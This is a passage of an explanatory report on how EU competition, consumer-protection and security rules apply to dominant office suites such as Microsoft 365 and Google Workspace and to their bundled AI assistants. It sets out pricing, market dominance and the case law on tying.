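# How EU competition and security rules apply to dominant office software and its AI assistants

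## Productivity suites, AI assistants and the European rules that may reach them

A productivity suite is a set of office programs for documents, spreadsheets, email and meetings that one vendor sells together by subscription. The best-known suites are Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Microsoft has added an AI assistant called Copilot to its suite, and Google has added one called Gemini. These assistants use language models to draft, search and summarise, and increasingly to carry out tasks for the user.

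European organisations buy most of this software from American firms. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that public administrations rely heavily on the Microsoft and Google suites, with only isolated moves to open-source alternatives such as LibreOffice. When the vendor of a suite also supplies an AI assistant, firms that sell only an assistant may lose customers for reasons that have little to do with quality, and customers who already depend on the vendor may come to depend on it for more of their work. No single European law deals with both concerns, but several laws with different purposes each cover part of the problem.

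### What a suite ties together

A business subscription to Microsoft 365 includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's price page, *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, also lists email on the customer's own domain through Exchange, chat and video meetings through Teams, file storage and joint editing through OneDrive, and Entra ID, which manages identities and access.

The identity service connects the other parts of the suite. An administrator creates one account for each employee, which opens the mailbox, shared files and meetings and carries the permissions that determine which files the employee may see. An organisation that wants to replace only its email therefore has to reconnect the calendar, meeting invitations and access rules. One that leaves altogether must first move its data out, because Microsoft deletes the data when a subscription is cancelled. Lock-in is the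 usual name for a situation in which the cost or difficulty of leaving keeps a customer with a vendor. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues also point to long-term contracts, proprietary file formats and network effects, meaning that a program becomes more useful to each customer as more of that customer's partners use it.

An assistant draws on all of these parts at once. When an employee asks Copilot in Word to draft a report about a client, Copilot searches the emails, chats, documents and meetings in the organisation's Microsoft 365 account, within the permissions the organisation has set. It passes the relevant passages to a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the model returns a draft. Microsoft calls the layer that supplies this context Work IQ. It combines an index of the customer's Microsoft 365 content with data from other business systems and a memory of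 the user's habits.

A rival assistant can run on the same language models, but it also needs access to the customer's mail and files, and Microsoft controls the technical route. Microsoft offers outside agents an interface, the Work IQ API, and charges for it by use, but includes Work IQ in its own Copilot licence.

### Three ways to sell the assistant

Vendors sell AI assistants as a paid extra, include them in the suite at no separate price, or bundle them into a more expensive tier. Microsoft does all three, while Google mainly includes its assistant in the suite. Prices below are in US dollars per user per month.

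Microsoft's oldest arrangement is to sell Copilot as a paid add-on. Muchiri (2026), in *Microsoft bietet Copilot jetzt separat an*, gives a price of $30 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and $21 for Copilot Business, the version for smaller firms. Buyers also needed a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription until Microsoft dropped that condition on 1 December 2026 (Microsoft, *Expanding the availability of Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft has closed the old add-on licence to new orders, though existing customers can renew it, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026).

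Customers can now buy Copilot without the Microsoft 365 suite, but this separate version does less than the one suite subscribers get. It includes chat, agents that carry out longer tasks, and plugins that reach files and calendars in Google Workspace. Work IQ and the Copilot built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs still require a Microsoft 365 licence. The distinction matters for tying, the practice of making one product available only together with another.

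Google also used to charge extra for Gemini. In January 2025 it added Gemini to its business and enterprise plans and raised their prices. ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover* reports that the Business Standard plan went from $12, or $32 with the Gemini add-on, to $14 with Gemini included. Customers who had been paying for Gemini saved $18, while those who had never wanted it paid $2 more. Google presented the change as simpler pricing. Even the cheapest edition, Business Starter, now includes Gemini's drafting help and email summaries in Gmail, although some features, such as help with scheduling, are available only in more expensive editions.

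Microsoft includes a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, in eligible Microsoft 365 plans at no extra cost, but in 2026 it reduced what the assistant offers. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 is paywalling most of Copilot in Office apps* (2026) reported a plan to withdraw it from the Office programs for some business customers without a paid licence. Microsoft introduced usage limits in November. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*, reported that Microsoft sets the thresholds without publishing them and gives administrators no way to see or adjust them.

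Both companies also charge for heavy use. Since 1 March 2026, Google has required a further add-on, AI Expanded Access, for higher use of advanced features such as video generation (Google, 2026). Microsoft bills its more autonomous functions, including Copilot Cowork and Autopilot, by consumption. Both suites therefore include only a basic allowance, and the price per user understates what an organisation with heavy users will pay.

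The more expensive tier for large organisations is Microsoft 365 E7, which went on sale on 1 May 2026 at $99 per user per month. Foley (2026), in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month*, describes it as a bundle of the previous top tier (E5), Copilot, a control system for AI agents, and identity and network tools. Microsoft says the parts would cost more if bought separately, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier*.

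Smaller firms can also buy a suite and Copilot together. Microsoft set a list price of $35 from July 2026 for Business Standard with Copilot Business. The suite alone costs $14, according to TTMS's *Microsoft 365 Licensing & Pricing 2026* (2026), a buyer's guide from an IT services firm, and Copilot Business costs $21, so the package carries no discount at list prices. In early December, however, Microsoft's page showed the package at $23.50 and Copilot Business alone at an introductory $18, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* (2026). A firm that bought the $14 suite and the $18 assistant separately would pay $32, or $8.50 more. Competition lawyers call it mixed bundling when a vendor sells products separately but charges less for them together. Microsoft's promotional terms run to 31 December 2026 and cover only the first year of a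 subscription, so the saving may not last.

| Offer | US price per user per month | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard | $14 | Copilot Chat, with usage limits |
| Copilot Business, without a suite | $21 ($18 in the first year) | Copilot, without Work IQ or the version inside the Office programs |
| Business Standard with Copilot | $35 list; $23.50 on Microsoft's page in early December | Full Copilot |
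| Microsoft 365 Copilot, without a suite | $30 | As for Copilot Business, for larger organisations |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 | Full Copilot, with agent controls and security tools |
| Google Workspace Business Standard | $14 | Gemini |
| Google Workspace Business Plus | $22 | Gemini |

Google has also advertised Business Plus at $11, half its list price, so its list prices, like Microsoft's, are a ceiling for some buyers.

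On 26 June 2026 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into how Microsoft raised the price of Microsoft 365 for consumers. The authority alleges that Microsoft automatically moved subscribers to a more expensive plan with Copilot unless they opted out, and gave them too little information to decide. The case concerns unfair commercial practices, a branch of consumer protection, although The Next Web's *Italy opens an antitrust probe into Microsoft 365's AI price rise* (2026) uses the word "antitrust" in its headline. The authority has to establish whether Microsoft misled or pressured its customers, but need not show that Microsoft is dominant or that any rival lost business. It has made no finding against the company.

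### Who makes and enforces the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces competition law. The main provision here is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A dominant position is market power that lets a firm act largely independently of competitors and customers. Holding one is lawful but brings special duties. The Commission can investigate a firm, order it to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also close a case without finding an infringement by making the firm's promises, known as commitments, binding. The firm can challenge a decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg. National competition authorities, such as Italy's, also apply Article 102.

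The Commission's other role is to propose new laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, must agree on the same text before a proposal becomes law, and they often change the Commission's draft heavily. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state must write a directive into its national law, so the details and dates can differ between countries.

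Policy papers, draft laws and laws in force are easy to confuse in news reports. In June 2026 the Commission published a package on what it calls technological sovereignty. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) introduces the package and is a "communication", a policy paper that states aims but creates no duties. The accompanying draft laws create duties only once Parliament and Council have adopted them and their date of application has arrived.

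Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A government can therefore keep a foreign supplier out of its military networks without EU approval, and the Commission has no general power to make that decision for it. To set common rules on risky suppliers, the EU has to use another power, usually its power to harmonise rules for the single market. The boundary between national and EU powers is disputed. The 5G security "toolbox" that member states and the Commission agreed in 2020 recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers but left the decisions to each government. In the same year, however, the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A binding European list of suppliers to avoid would fall in this disputed area.

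### Whom the rules bind

When a bank subscribes to Microsoft 365 with Copilot, the questions under competition law are whether Microsoft is dominant and whether its terms of sale shut out rival assistants. The bank has no duties under this law and would appear in a case only as a witness or complainant.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) also binds the vendor. In an Article 102 case the Commission must prove that a particular practice is abusive, whereas under the DMA it first designates a company as a gatekeeper for a listed service that is an important gateway between businesses and their users, and a fixed set of duties then follows. Designation applies to individual services, not to everything the company sells. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), published on 8 December, identifies the designated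 Microsoft service as Azure, its cloud computing platform. The decision does not name Microsoft 365 or Copilot. Microsoft and Amazon have six months to comply, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, while a separate investigation into how well the DMA suits cloud services continues.

Resilience rules mainly bind the customer. A bank must know which suppliers it depends on, manage the risk that one of them fails, and plan how it would leave. Its supervisor can hold the bank responsible even if the supplier has broken no law and charges a fair price. The rules affect the supplier indirectly, when the bank asks for contract terms that it needs to meet its own duties. But if the financial sector depends heavily enough on a technology supplier, EU authorities can designate it a critical third-party provider and oversee it directly.

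Security rules restrict which suppliers an organisation may use, regardless of quality or price. The proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, known as Cybersecurity Act 2, would limit the role of high-risk suppliers in critical infrastructure, and a supplier's ties to a country of concern would determine whether the rules cover it. According to the European Commission, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require governments to assess sovereignty risks and choose European alternatives where necessary. Both proposals could apply to a supplier that has committed no abuse.

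The same subscription can therefore comply with one set of rules and breach another. If Microsoft sold Copilot separately and at a fair price, the tying problem might disappear, but the bank would still depend on one supplier for its mail, files and identities. A diversification duty, which would require the bank to buy from several suppliers, could reduce that dependence without changing Microsoft's terms for other customers. The main instruments stood as follows in early December 2026.

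| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 102 TFEU | Any firm with a dominant position | In force since 1958 |
| Digital Markets Act | Gatekeepers, for their designated services | In force; duties for Azure and Amazon's cloud apply from June 2027 |
| Changes to the Digital Markets Act's cloud duties | Cloud gatekeepers, if the Commission acts | Only under investigation; no draft rules |
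| Data Act | Cloud providers, which must help customers switch | In force; applies since September 2025 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that sell to consumers | In force through national laws |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms; critical third-party providers | In force; applies since January 2025 |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | In force; deadline for national laws passed in October 2024 |
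| Cybersecurity Act 2 | Organisations in critical sectors and, through them, high-risk suppliers | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly public bodies that buy cloud and AI services | Proposed in June 2026 |

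## When a software vendor is dominant

An Article 102 case about office software has to begin with proof that the vendor is dominant. In its 1991 judgment on the nail-gun maker Hilti, available free on BAILII, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) described dominance as a position of economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition and behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. In practice, such a firm can raise prices or let quality slip without losing enough business to make doing so unprofitable.

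In *Michelin* (1983) the Court of Justice said that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. A dominant vendor that sells its programs only as a set can be abusing its position, although a small vendor may do the same.

### Drawing the market

The Commission must prove that a firm is dominant. It first defines the market, then measures the firm's share, and then examines whether new entrants, the ease of switching or powerful buyers limit the firm's market power.

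Whether a software vendor is dominant depends largely on how its market is defined. The Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991), a case about a chemicals producer, that a market consists of products particularly suited to a constant need and only partly interchangeable with others. Economists test this by imagining that one company controls every online office suite and permanently raises the price by 5 or 10%. If so many customers would switch to desktop programs that the increase would lose money, the market includes desktop programs too, and the test is repeated with the wider group. The test can mislead when the vendor is already dominant, because it may already charge as much as customers will bear. A further increase would then drive them to poor substitutes, making the market look wider than it is.

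Whether a vendor is dominant can depend on how the market is defined. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues estimate that Microsoft has only about 10% of the European enterprise software market, behind SAP with 20% and Oracle with 18%. That market also includes accounting systems and customer databases. For office programs alone, they put Microsoft's share at 90%. The narrower definition is sounder because an accounting system can't replace a word processor.

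While investigating how Microsoft sold Teams, the European Commission defined the market as productivity applications for professional use that vendors supply as online services. The definition appears in its *Meddelande från kommissionen som offentliggörs i enlighet med artikel 27.4* (2025), the Swedish text of a notice in the EU's Official Journal. Microsoft's products in this market are Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. The definition excludes households, copies of Office that a customer buys once and installs, and Teams, which the Commission treated as a separate product. The market is worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. It includes Google Workspace. On a literal reading, it excludes LibreOffice, which most users install on their own computers, though LibreOffice could still restrain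 Microsoft's prices.

This finding was preliminary, and Microsoft disagreed with the Commission's objections. The case ended in September 2025 with commitments from Microsoft, so the Commission never had to prove dominance, and no court has reviewed its market definition. In a new case, the Commission would have to analyse the market afresh, as the General Court required in *Coca-Cola* (2000).

### Measuring the share

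The best-known rule on market shares also comes from *AKZO*. A very large share is in itself evidence of dominance, "save in exceptional circumstances", and the Court of Justice counted 50% as very large. Once the Commission has proved such a share, the firm has to show why it does not reflect real market power. The Commission need not rely on the presumption, and according to a paper the OECD published on such presumptions in EU law, it may add other evidence. A firm with a share below 50% can also be dominant. In 1978 the Court of Justice upheld a finding of dominance against United Brands, a banana supplier with 40 to 45% of its market.

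In the best recent European figures, Microsoft's market share is far above the threshold for presuming dominance. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon, which gives Microsoft 90% and Google 10% of office software in the EU in 2023. For collaboration software, Microsoft has 84%, Google 9% and all other vendors 7%.

These are estimates based on press articles and the commercial data service Statista, and it is unclear from the chart whether they count revenue, subscribers or organisations. They also cover office software in general within the EU, whereas the market the Commission defined is worldwide and online only. Another estimate in the same study, also about 90% for Microsoft, comes from the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group that includes Google. An authority would want the vendors' own sales data before relying on any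 of these figures.

Free software raises a more specific doubt, because Microsoft's 90% and Google's 10% of office software add up to 100% and leave no room for it. Shares measured by revenue would not count LibreOffice, which is free. But the omission would have to be very large to matter. If the shares are of users, free suites would need another 80 users for every 100 on Microsoft and Google combined to bring Microsoft's share down to half. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues found that European and open-source alternatives hold only a small fraction of the market.

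They also cite a finding by Proton, a Swiss vendor of encrypted email, that over 74% of listed European companies rely on American email services. Proton's count combines Microsoft, Google and security firms such as Cisco, so it shows how much Europe depends on American suppliers but not whether one of them is dominant, meaning able to ignore the others.

### What could hold the vendor in check

In *Cisco* (2013), a case about Microsoft's purchase of Skype, the General Court accepted that a share of 80 to 90% in one kind of consumer video call was weak evidence of market power, because the sector was young and such shares could disappear quickly. That was a merger case, however, and office software is a much older business. Google's share of office software grows by about 1 to 2% a year, according to Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues. If they mean percentage points, and the 2-point rate holds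 from 2023, Microsoft's share would reach 50% in 2043.

Newcomers face obstacles besides Microsoft's reputation. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, explains in *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) that makers of business software need the best possible compatibility with Microsoft's products. Microsoft sets the technical conditions for these firms and competes with many of them. It also sells a broad range of products that work together, which gives it an advantage over rivals active in only one part of the field. The authority cites Teams as an example of how quickly Microsoft can build a strong position in a new market.

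Lock-in also discourages existing customers from switching. *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is concerned that Microsoft makes switching too difficult. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that customers as small as a parish council have described their lock-in to the CMA. People who answer a regulator's call for comments are more likely than others to have a grievance, so such accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The CMA has proposed regulating Microsoft's business software under a separate British regime and has until 13 February 2027 to decide (*Proposed decision*, 2026).

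Strong buyers can sometimes neutralise a seller's market power. A government with tens of thousands of users can bargain harder than a small firm, provided that its threat to leave is credible. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for example, began moving some 30,000 workplaces from Microsoft to LibreOffice in 2024. In its 2009 guidance on Article 102, however, the Commission gave little weight to buyer power that shields only a limited group of customers. A state's departure from Microsoft does not lower the list price that a dental practice pays for a standard business plan.

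### Microsoft's case against its own market power

Most of the counter-evidence comes from Microsoft, which replied to the CMA in June 2026. Microsoft (2026) argues that Google Workspace competes vigorously and has won large companies and public bodies as customers. It also lists Zoho Workplace, OnlyOffice, WPS Office, LibreOffice and Apple's iWork as competing suites, and Slack, Zoom, Box and Dropbox as specialists that have expanded into its markets.

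Its most concrete number comes from Okta, which sells identity services: 48% of Okta's customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. This shows that one organisation can use both suites. But Okta's customers are not a representative sample, because they have already chosen an independent supplier for a function that Microsoft includes in its suite. The number also doesn't measure how many employees use each suite, so a company that gives Google Workspace to one newly acquired subsidiary and Microsoft 365 to everyone else counts the same as one that splits its staff evenly. Organisations that use both suites also still pay Microsoft's prices.

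Microsoft also argues that competition from AI is inconsistent with "entrenched" market power. It says that small teams can now build programs that rival established ones, and it points to the spread of competing assistants such as ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in 2026, and Google's Gemini, which had more than 900 million monthly users. These figures include consumers and measure the use of assistants, so they would weaken the case for dominance in office software only if organisations cancelled suite subscriptions, or won better terms, because they had an assistant. Microsoft's submission gives no figures on either. "Entrenched" is also a term from the British test, which looks five years ahead. Under Article 102 the Commission has to prove dominance for the period of the alleged abuse, so the possibility that a rival will overtake Microsoft in 2030 is a weak defence of its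 conduct in 2026.

On this evidence, Microsoft would struggle to rebut the presumption of dominance. It could still dispute how the market is defined, and AI assistants may give it new grounds to do so.

### Dominant in office software but not in assistants

A vendor that is proven to dominate office software can breach Article 102 by using that power to win customers for its AI assistant, even if the assistant trails ChatGPT. Article 102 requires dominance, abuse and a link between them, but the harm may fall in a neighbouring market where the firm is not dominant. The Commission reasoned this way about Teams. It alleged dominance only in office applications, and objected that tying had given Teams a distribution advantage that rivals could not match.

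A dominant suite vendor may act only in the assistant market, for example by selling an assistant at a very low price to any company, with or without the suite. No condition of sale or discount then connects the offer to the dominant product, so the Commission would need a further reason to apply Article 102. The Court of Justice accepted such a reason in *Tetra Pak II* (1996). Tetra Pak held over 90% of the market for sterile drinks cartons and a leading position in ordinary cartons, and many customers bought both. The Court held that these close links justified applying Article 102 to its conduct in the ordinary-carton market as well, but only because the circumstances were special. Microsoft sells its assistant largely to its existing suite customers, so the Commission could make a similar argument, but a case based on the terms of the suite would be easier to prove.

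This analysis assumes that people work in office programs and use an assistant for help. If the assistant becomes the main place of work, Microsoft might or might not remain dominant. An employee who asks an assistant for a budget, a contract and three emails may never open Excel, Word or Outlook. If employers came to treat a ChatGPT subscription as a replacement for the suite, the two would belong in one market, and Microsoft's share of it could be far below 90%. OpenAI or Google might then be the firm with special duties.

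The same change could also strengthen Microsoft. If rival assistants get worse or more expensive access to the mail and files that customers keep with Microsoft, those customers have a reason to use Microsoft's assistant even if they no longer care about Word. Microsoft's power would then come from its control of customers' data, which a market definition limited to the four programs would not cover.

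Customers' choices will show which account is right. If many companies cancel Microsoft 365 and buy Copilot without a suite, as they now can, assistants are becoming substitutes for office programs. If nearly every buyer keeps the suite, the assistant is an addition to it. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* partly avoids the difficulty because it describes a suite by its functions and covers new products that share them. The Commission cannot do the same under Article 102, and would have to prove where the market's boundary lay at the time of the conduct.

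### Germany's finding of paramount significance

Germany has a rule that depends less on market boundaries. Since 2021, Section 19a of its Competition Act has allowed the Bundeskartellamt to designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It weighs the company's dominance in particular markets, financial strength, access to data, presence in connected markets and importance to other firms, but dominance is not required. The authority designated Microsoft on 27 September 2024 (Bundeskartellamt, *Decision and case summary in Microsoft Section 19a proceeding published*, 2024).

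In announcing its designation of Microsoft, the Bundeskartellamt attributed dominance to Windows in the market for PC operating systems but wrote only of "very strong market positions" in productivity software, so the designation does not prove that Microsoft dominates office software. The authority based its case on how Microsoft's products work together and mentioned that Copilot runs in many of them. The designation covers the whole company for five years, until September 2029. The authority emphasised that it can therefore act on practices outside the Digital Markets Act, whose gatekeeper rules then covered only Windows and LinkedIn among Microsoft's services.

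Designation does not itself prohibit any practice, so the authority has to open a second proceeding to ban a particular one. The statute lists the kinds of practice it may ban, including favouring the company's own products, obstructing interoperability and making the use of one product depend on another. The authority can ban such links even in markets where the company is not dominant but can expand quickly, a description that fits AI assistants well. The company has to prove any objective justification. This law is therefore stricter than Article 102 for the vendor in the hard case above, but it applies only in Germany.

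So far the authority does not appear to have used these powers against Copilot or any other Microsoft product. The German software company Nextcloud complained in 2021 about Microsoft's bundling of OneDrive storage with Windows. *German anti-trust authority moves towards investigation into Microsoft after complaint by Nextcloud* (Poortvliet, 2024), written for Nextcloud, presented the designation as a first step towards an investigation. But the Bundeskartellamt announced at the time that it had not decided whether to examine any specific practice. On its case page, *Proceeding against Microsoft*, it still notes that the decision does not assess Microsoft's conduct. Its annual report for 2025/26 describes AI's influence on market power as a growing concern, but the main cases in it involve Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple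 und Amazon weiter ins Visier*.

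## The legal test for tying one product to another

A dominant vendor breaks Article 102 if it refuses to sell a product customers need unless they also take a second one, when this can shut rivals out of the market and the vendor has no good justification. Lawyers call the first product the tying product and the second the tied product. The General Court set out the test in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007) and applied it again in *Google Android* (2022). The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026.

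The Microsoft case concerned Windows Media Player, a program for playing music and video. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems by supplying Windows only with the player built in, to the disadvantage of rivals such as RealNetworks. The General Court upheld that finding.

The Google case concerned phones that run Android, Google's operating system. Phone makers wanted the Play Store, from which users download apps. From 2011, Google licensed the store only to makers that also pre-installed its search app, and from 2012 they had to pre-install its browser, Chrome, as well, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026). The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. The General Court annulled one part of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The reduced fine stands,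 according to the Court of Justice's press release *Google Android* (2026).

To establish an unlawful tie, the Commission must prove that:

- the vendor is dominant in the market for the tying product;
- the tying product and the tied product are two separate products;
- customers have no choice to obtain the tying product without the tied one;
- the tie can foreclose competition.

The vendor can then avoid an infringement finding only by proving that the tie is objectively justified. In practice the burden shifts back and forth between the Commission and the vendor. If the Commission's evidence is strong enough to need an explanation and the vendor offers none, a court may treat the Commission's point as proved.

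On 3 September 2026, two years after publishing a draft, the European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which restate this test and cover conduct that excludes competitors. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) points out, although national courts and authorities may follow them. The EU courts can interpret Article 102 differently.

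### Dominance in the tying product

Microsoft did not dispute that it dominated PC operating systems, where Windows had a share above 90%. Google contested its dominance, including in app stores for Android, but the General Court rejected its challenge.

Microsoft used Windows to gain ground in media players, a market it did not dominate. Google already dominated internet search, and the Commission concluded that it had tied its apps to protect that position and the advertising revenue that came with it. Article 102 covers both strategies. A tie can also protect the tying product by shutting rivals out of a market where they need a foothold before they can challenge that product.

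### Two products or one

Microsoft argued that Windows and its media player were a single product because nobody wanted an operating system that could not play media. The General Court rejected this argument because it would make most pairs of complementary products count as one. Nobody wants a nail gun without nails, but in *Hilti* the courts treated nails, which independent firms also made, as a separate product.

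The European Commission treats two products as distinct if "an appreciable number of customers" would, given the choice, obtain the tied product from another supplier. In the Media Player case, several companies specialised in media players, and Microsoft itself offered its player separately, including for other operating systems. The player and Windows were distinct products despite their technical integration, since merging the code of two products is not enough to make them one.

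This question differs from market definition because tied products are usually complements rather than substitutes. In the Google case, the Commission found that the Play Store, the search app and Chrome were distinct products. Google's challenge to the ties focused on foreclosure and justification.

### No real choice

Lawyers call the absence of choice "coercion". To prove it, the Commission only has to show that customers cannot get the tying product without the tied one. It does not have to show threats or pressure.

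In both cases the direct customers were manufacturers, which passed the tied products on to the public. A PC maker that licensed Windows received the media player with it, and so did everyone who bought the computer. Microsoft argued that it charged nothing extra for the player and that users could ignore it and install another, but the General Court still found coercion. In the Google case, phone makers could pre-install rival search apps beside Google's, but they could not have the Play Store without Google's search app.

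A vendor can coerce customers through product design as well as by contract. The European Commission also treats it as coercion when a vendor builds a product that works only with the tied product or becomes seriously worse without it. An option to uninstall the tied product does not usually rule out coercion, and the Commission took this view in its 2025 decision on Teams, but it considers such options when it examines foreclosure. Coercion can affect only some customers, though a tie that reaches few of them is less likely to foreclose competition.

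### Foreclosure when rival products are free

In older cases, the courts could infer foreclosure from the tie itself. Tetra Pak, for example, required buyers of its packaging machines to buy its cartons too, so rival carton makers could not sell to them. Foreclosure is harder to infer with software, because a user who finds Google's search app on a new phone can install another for free. The General Court therefore accepted in both the Microsoft and Google cases that the Commission had to examine the tie's effects closely.

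The Commission must show that the tie is capable of excluding competitors or hindering their growth. This possibility must be more than hypothetical, but the Commission does not have to prove that any rival has left the market.

Tying Windows Media Player to Windows harmed competition because it put the player on almost every new PC. Rivals could offer downloads or make deals with PC makers, but they could not match that coverage. Websites offering music and video, and developers whose programs relied on a player, therefore had good reason to support the one nearly all their users already had. Their support made Microsoft's player more useful, which made it even harder for rivals to attract websites and developers.

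Google's tie relied more on status quo bias, users' tendency to keep the apps they find on a new phone. Google responded that rivals could still reach users because phone makers were free to pre-install competing apps and users were free to download them.

The General Court accepted that these options existed but found that they made little difference. Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators that agreed not to pre-install a rival search service. Between 2011 and 2016, such agreements covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Users seldom downloaded competing search apps and browsers, or did so on too few devices to offset Google's advantage. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges could consider the revenue-sharing agreements as context even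 where they were lawful.

Google also argued that people used its apps because they were better. When the Commission announced its decision in 2018, it reported that Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices in 2016, but under 25% on Windows phones, where Microsoft had pre-installed its own search engine, Bing. People who chose a Microsoft phone may have liked Microsoft's services more than most, so the gap may not be due entirely to pre-installation. But the difference in taste would have to be very large to explain all of it.

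The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Google in court, objected that the General Court had confused correlation with causation. It argued that the legality of pre-installation would then depend on whether users downloaded competing services, rather than on whether they were free to. The Court of Justice answered that the Commission had established the status quo bias with other evidence and had used market shares only to confirm it. Once a tie has distorted users' choices, it may be impossible to separate the effect of the tie from the effect of the apps' quality, so Google had to prove that its apps were better and that this explained their use.

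This rule is demanding for a vendor whose product is superior, because a pre-installed app can have high usage whether it is good or mediocre. But the vendor is better placed than the Commission to find the evidence, for example by measuring how often people choose its product on devices that come without it.

Google also argued that the Commission should have compared the market with a hypothetical one without the ties. It said that without pre-installation it might not have been able to offer Android for free. The Court held that such a comparison is one way to prove cause and effect but is not required.

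The Commission's 2024 draft guidelines proposed to presume that five kinds of conduct, including certain forms of tying, have exclusionary effects. The dominant company would then have had to disprove those effects (White & Case, *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, 2026). Akman, Fumagalli and Motta's *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses* (2024) supported presumptions for some practices on economic grounds but opposed one for tying.

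The final text, which has applied since October 2026, contains no presumption for tying. The Commission must still show that each tie can foreclose competition, although it may do so briefly where the facts are clear. It intends to look more closely where the tied product is free and alternatives are easy to obtain. The main factors are whether the tie gives the vendor an advantage that rivals are unlikely to offset, how closely customers' demand for the two products overlaps, and how hard it is to enter the tied market. User inertia also counts, but according to a footnote it may be weaker among business customers. This could help a vendor of office software, because a company's IT department compares products more deliberately than someone setting up a new phone.

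### When the as-efficient-competitor test applies

Google's broadest objection was that the Commission had not shown that the ties could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. Competition law does not protect inefficient firms from losing customers. If an equally efficient rival could match the dominant firm's offer and still make a profit, a rival that cannot may have higher costs or a worse product.

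Authorities usually apply the as-efficient-competitor test to prices. They calculate whether a competitor with the dominant firm's costs, but without its dominant position, could match the offer without making a loss. Because the test uses the dominant firm's costs, the firm can check its prices in advance without knowing what its rivals spend.

Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court on the appeal, wrote in 2025 that one of the main questions was whether this test was needed (Kokott (2025)). The Court followed her advice and held that the Commission could condemn Google's ties without it. Offering one product only together with another departs, in principle, from competition on the merits, meaning competition through better products or lower prices. No calculation is needed to establish whether customers have a choice.

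Testing whether an equally efficient rival could survive a tie can also be meaningless in digital markets. A search engine improves as more people use it, because their queries provide data and revenue. If a tie keeps users away from a new search engine, that engine may never become as efficient as Google. The test would miss this harm because it assumes that an equally efficient rival already exists.

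The same Google case shows that the test still matters for exclusivity payments. The Commission had applied it to payments Google made on condition that phone makers and network operators pre-install no rival search service on any device in an agreed range. The General Court found four errors in the Commission's reasoning and concluded that it had overstated how much of the market the payments covered. The court therefore annulled the finding that these payments were abusive in themselves, but upheld the findings on tying.

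Law firms that advise companies have criticised this approach. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make an abuse easier to establish. Freshfields argues that the guidelines concentrate on the case law that helps the Commission, for example in their treatment of the as-efficient-competitor principle. On tying, however, the guidelines are close to the July judgment, in which the Court held that the as-efficient-competitor test was unnecessary. The criticism is stronger for discounts, where courts have used the test more often.

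### Mixed bundling

Mixed bundling lets customers buy each product alone, so the tying test does not fit. The European Commission assesses it under its rules on conditional discounts, which normally start with the as-efficient-competitor test. Pure bundling, where the vendor sells neither product alone, falls under the tying test.

Suppose a dominant vendor sells an office suite for €20 per month and an add-on for €15, or both for €26. A customer who buys the add-on from a rival pays €20 for the suite and loses the €9 discount, so the rival must charge no more than €6 to match the €26 bundle. The Commission therefore assigns the whole discount to the add-on and treats €6 as its effective price.

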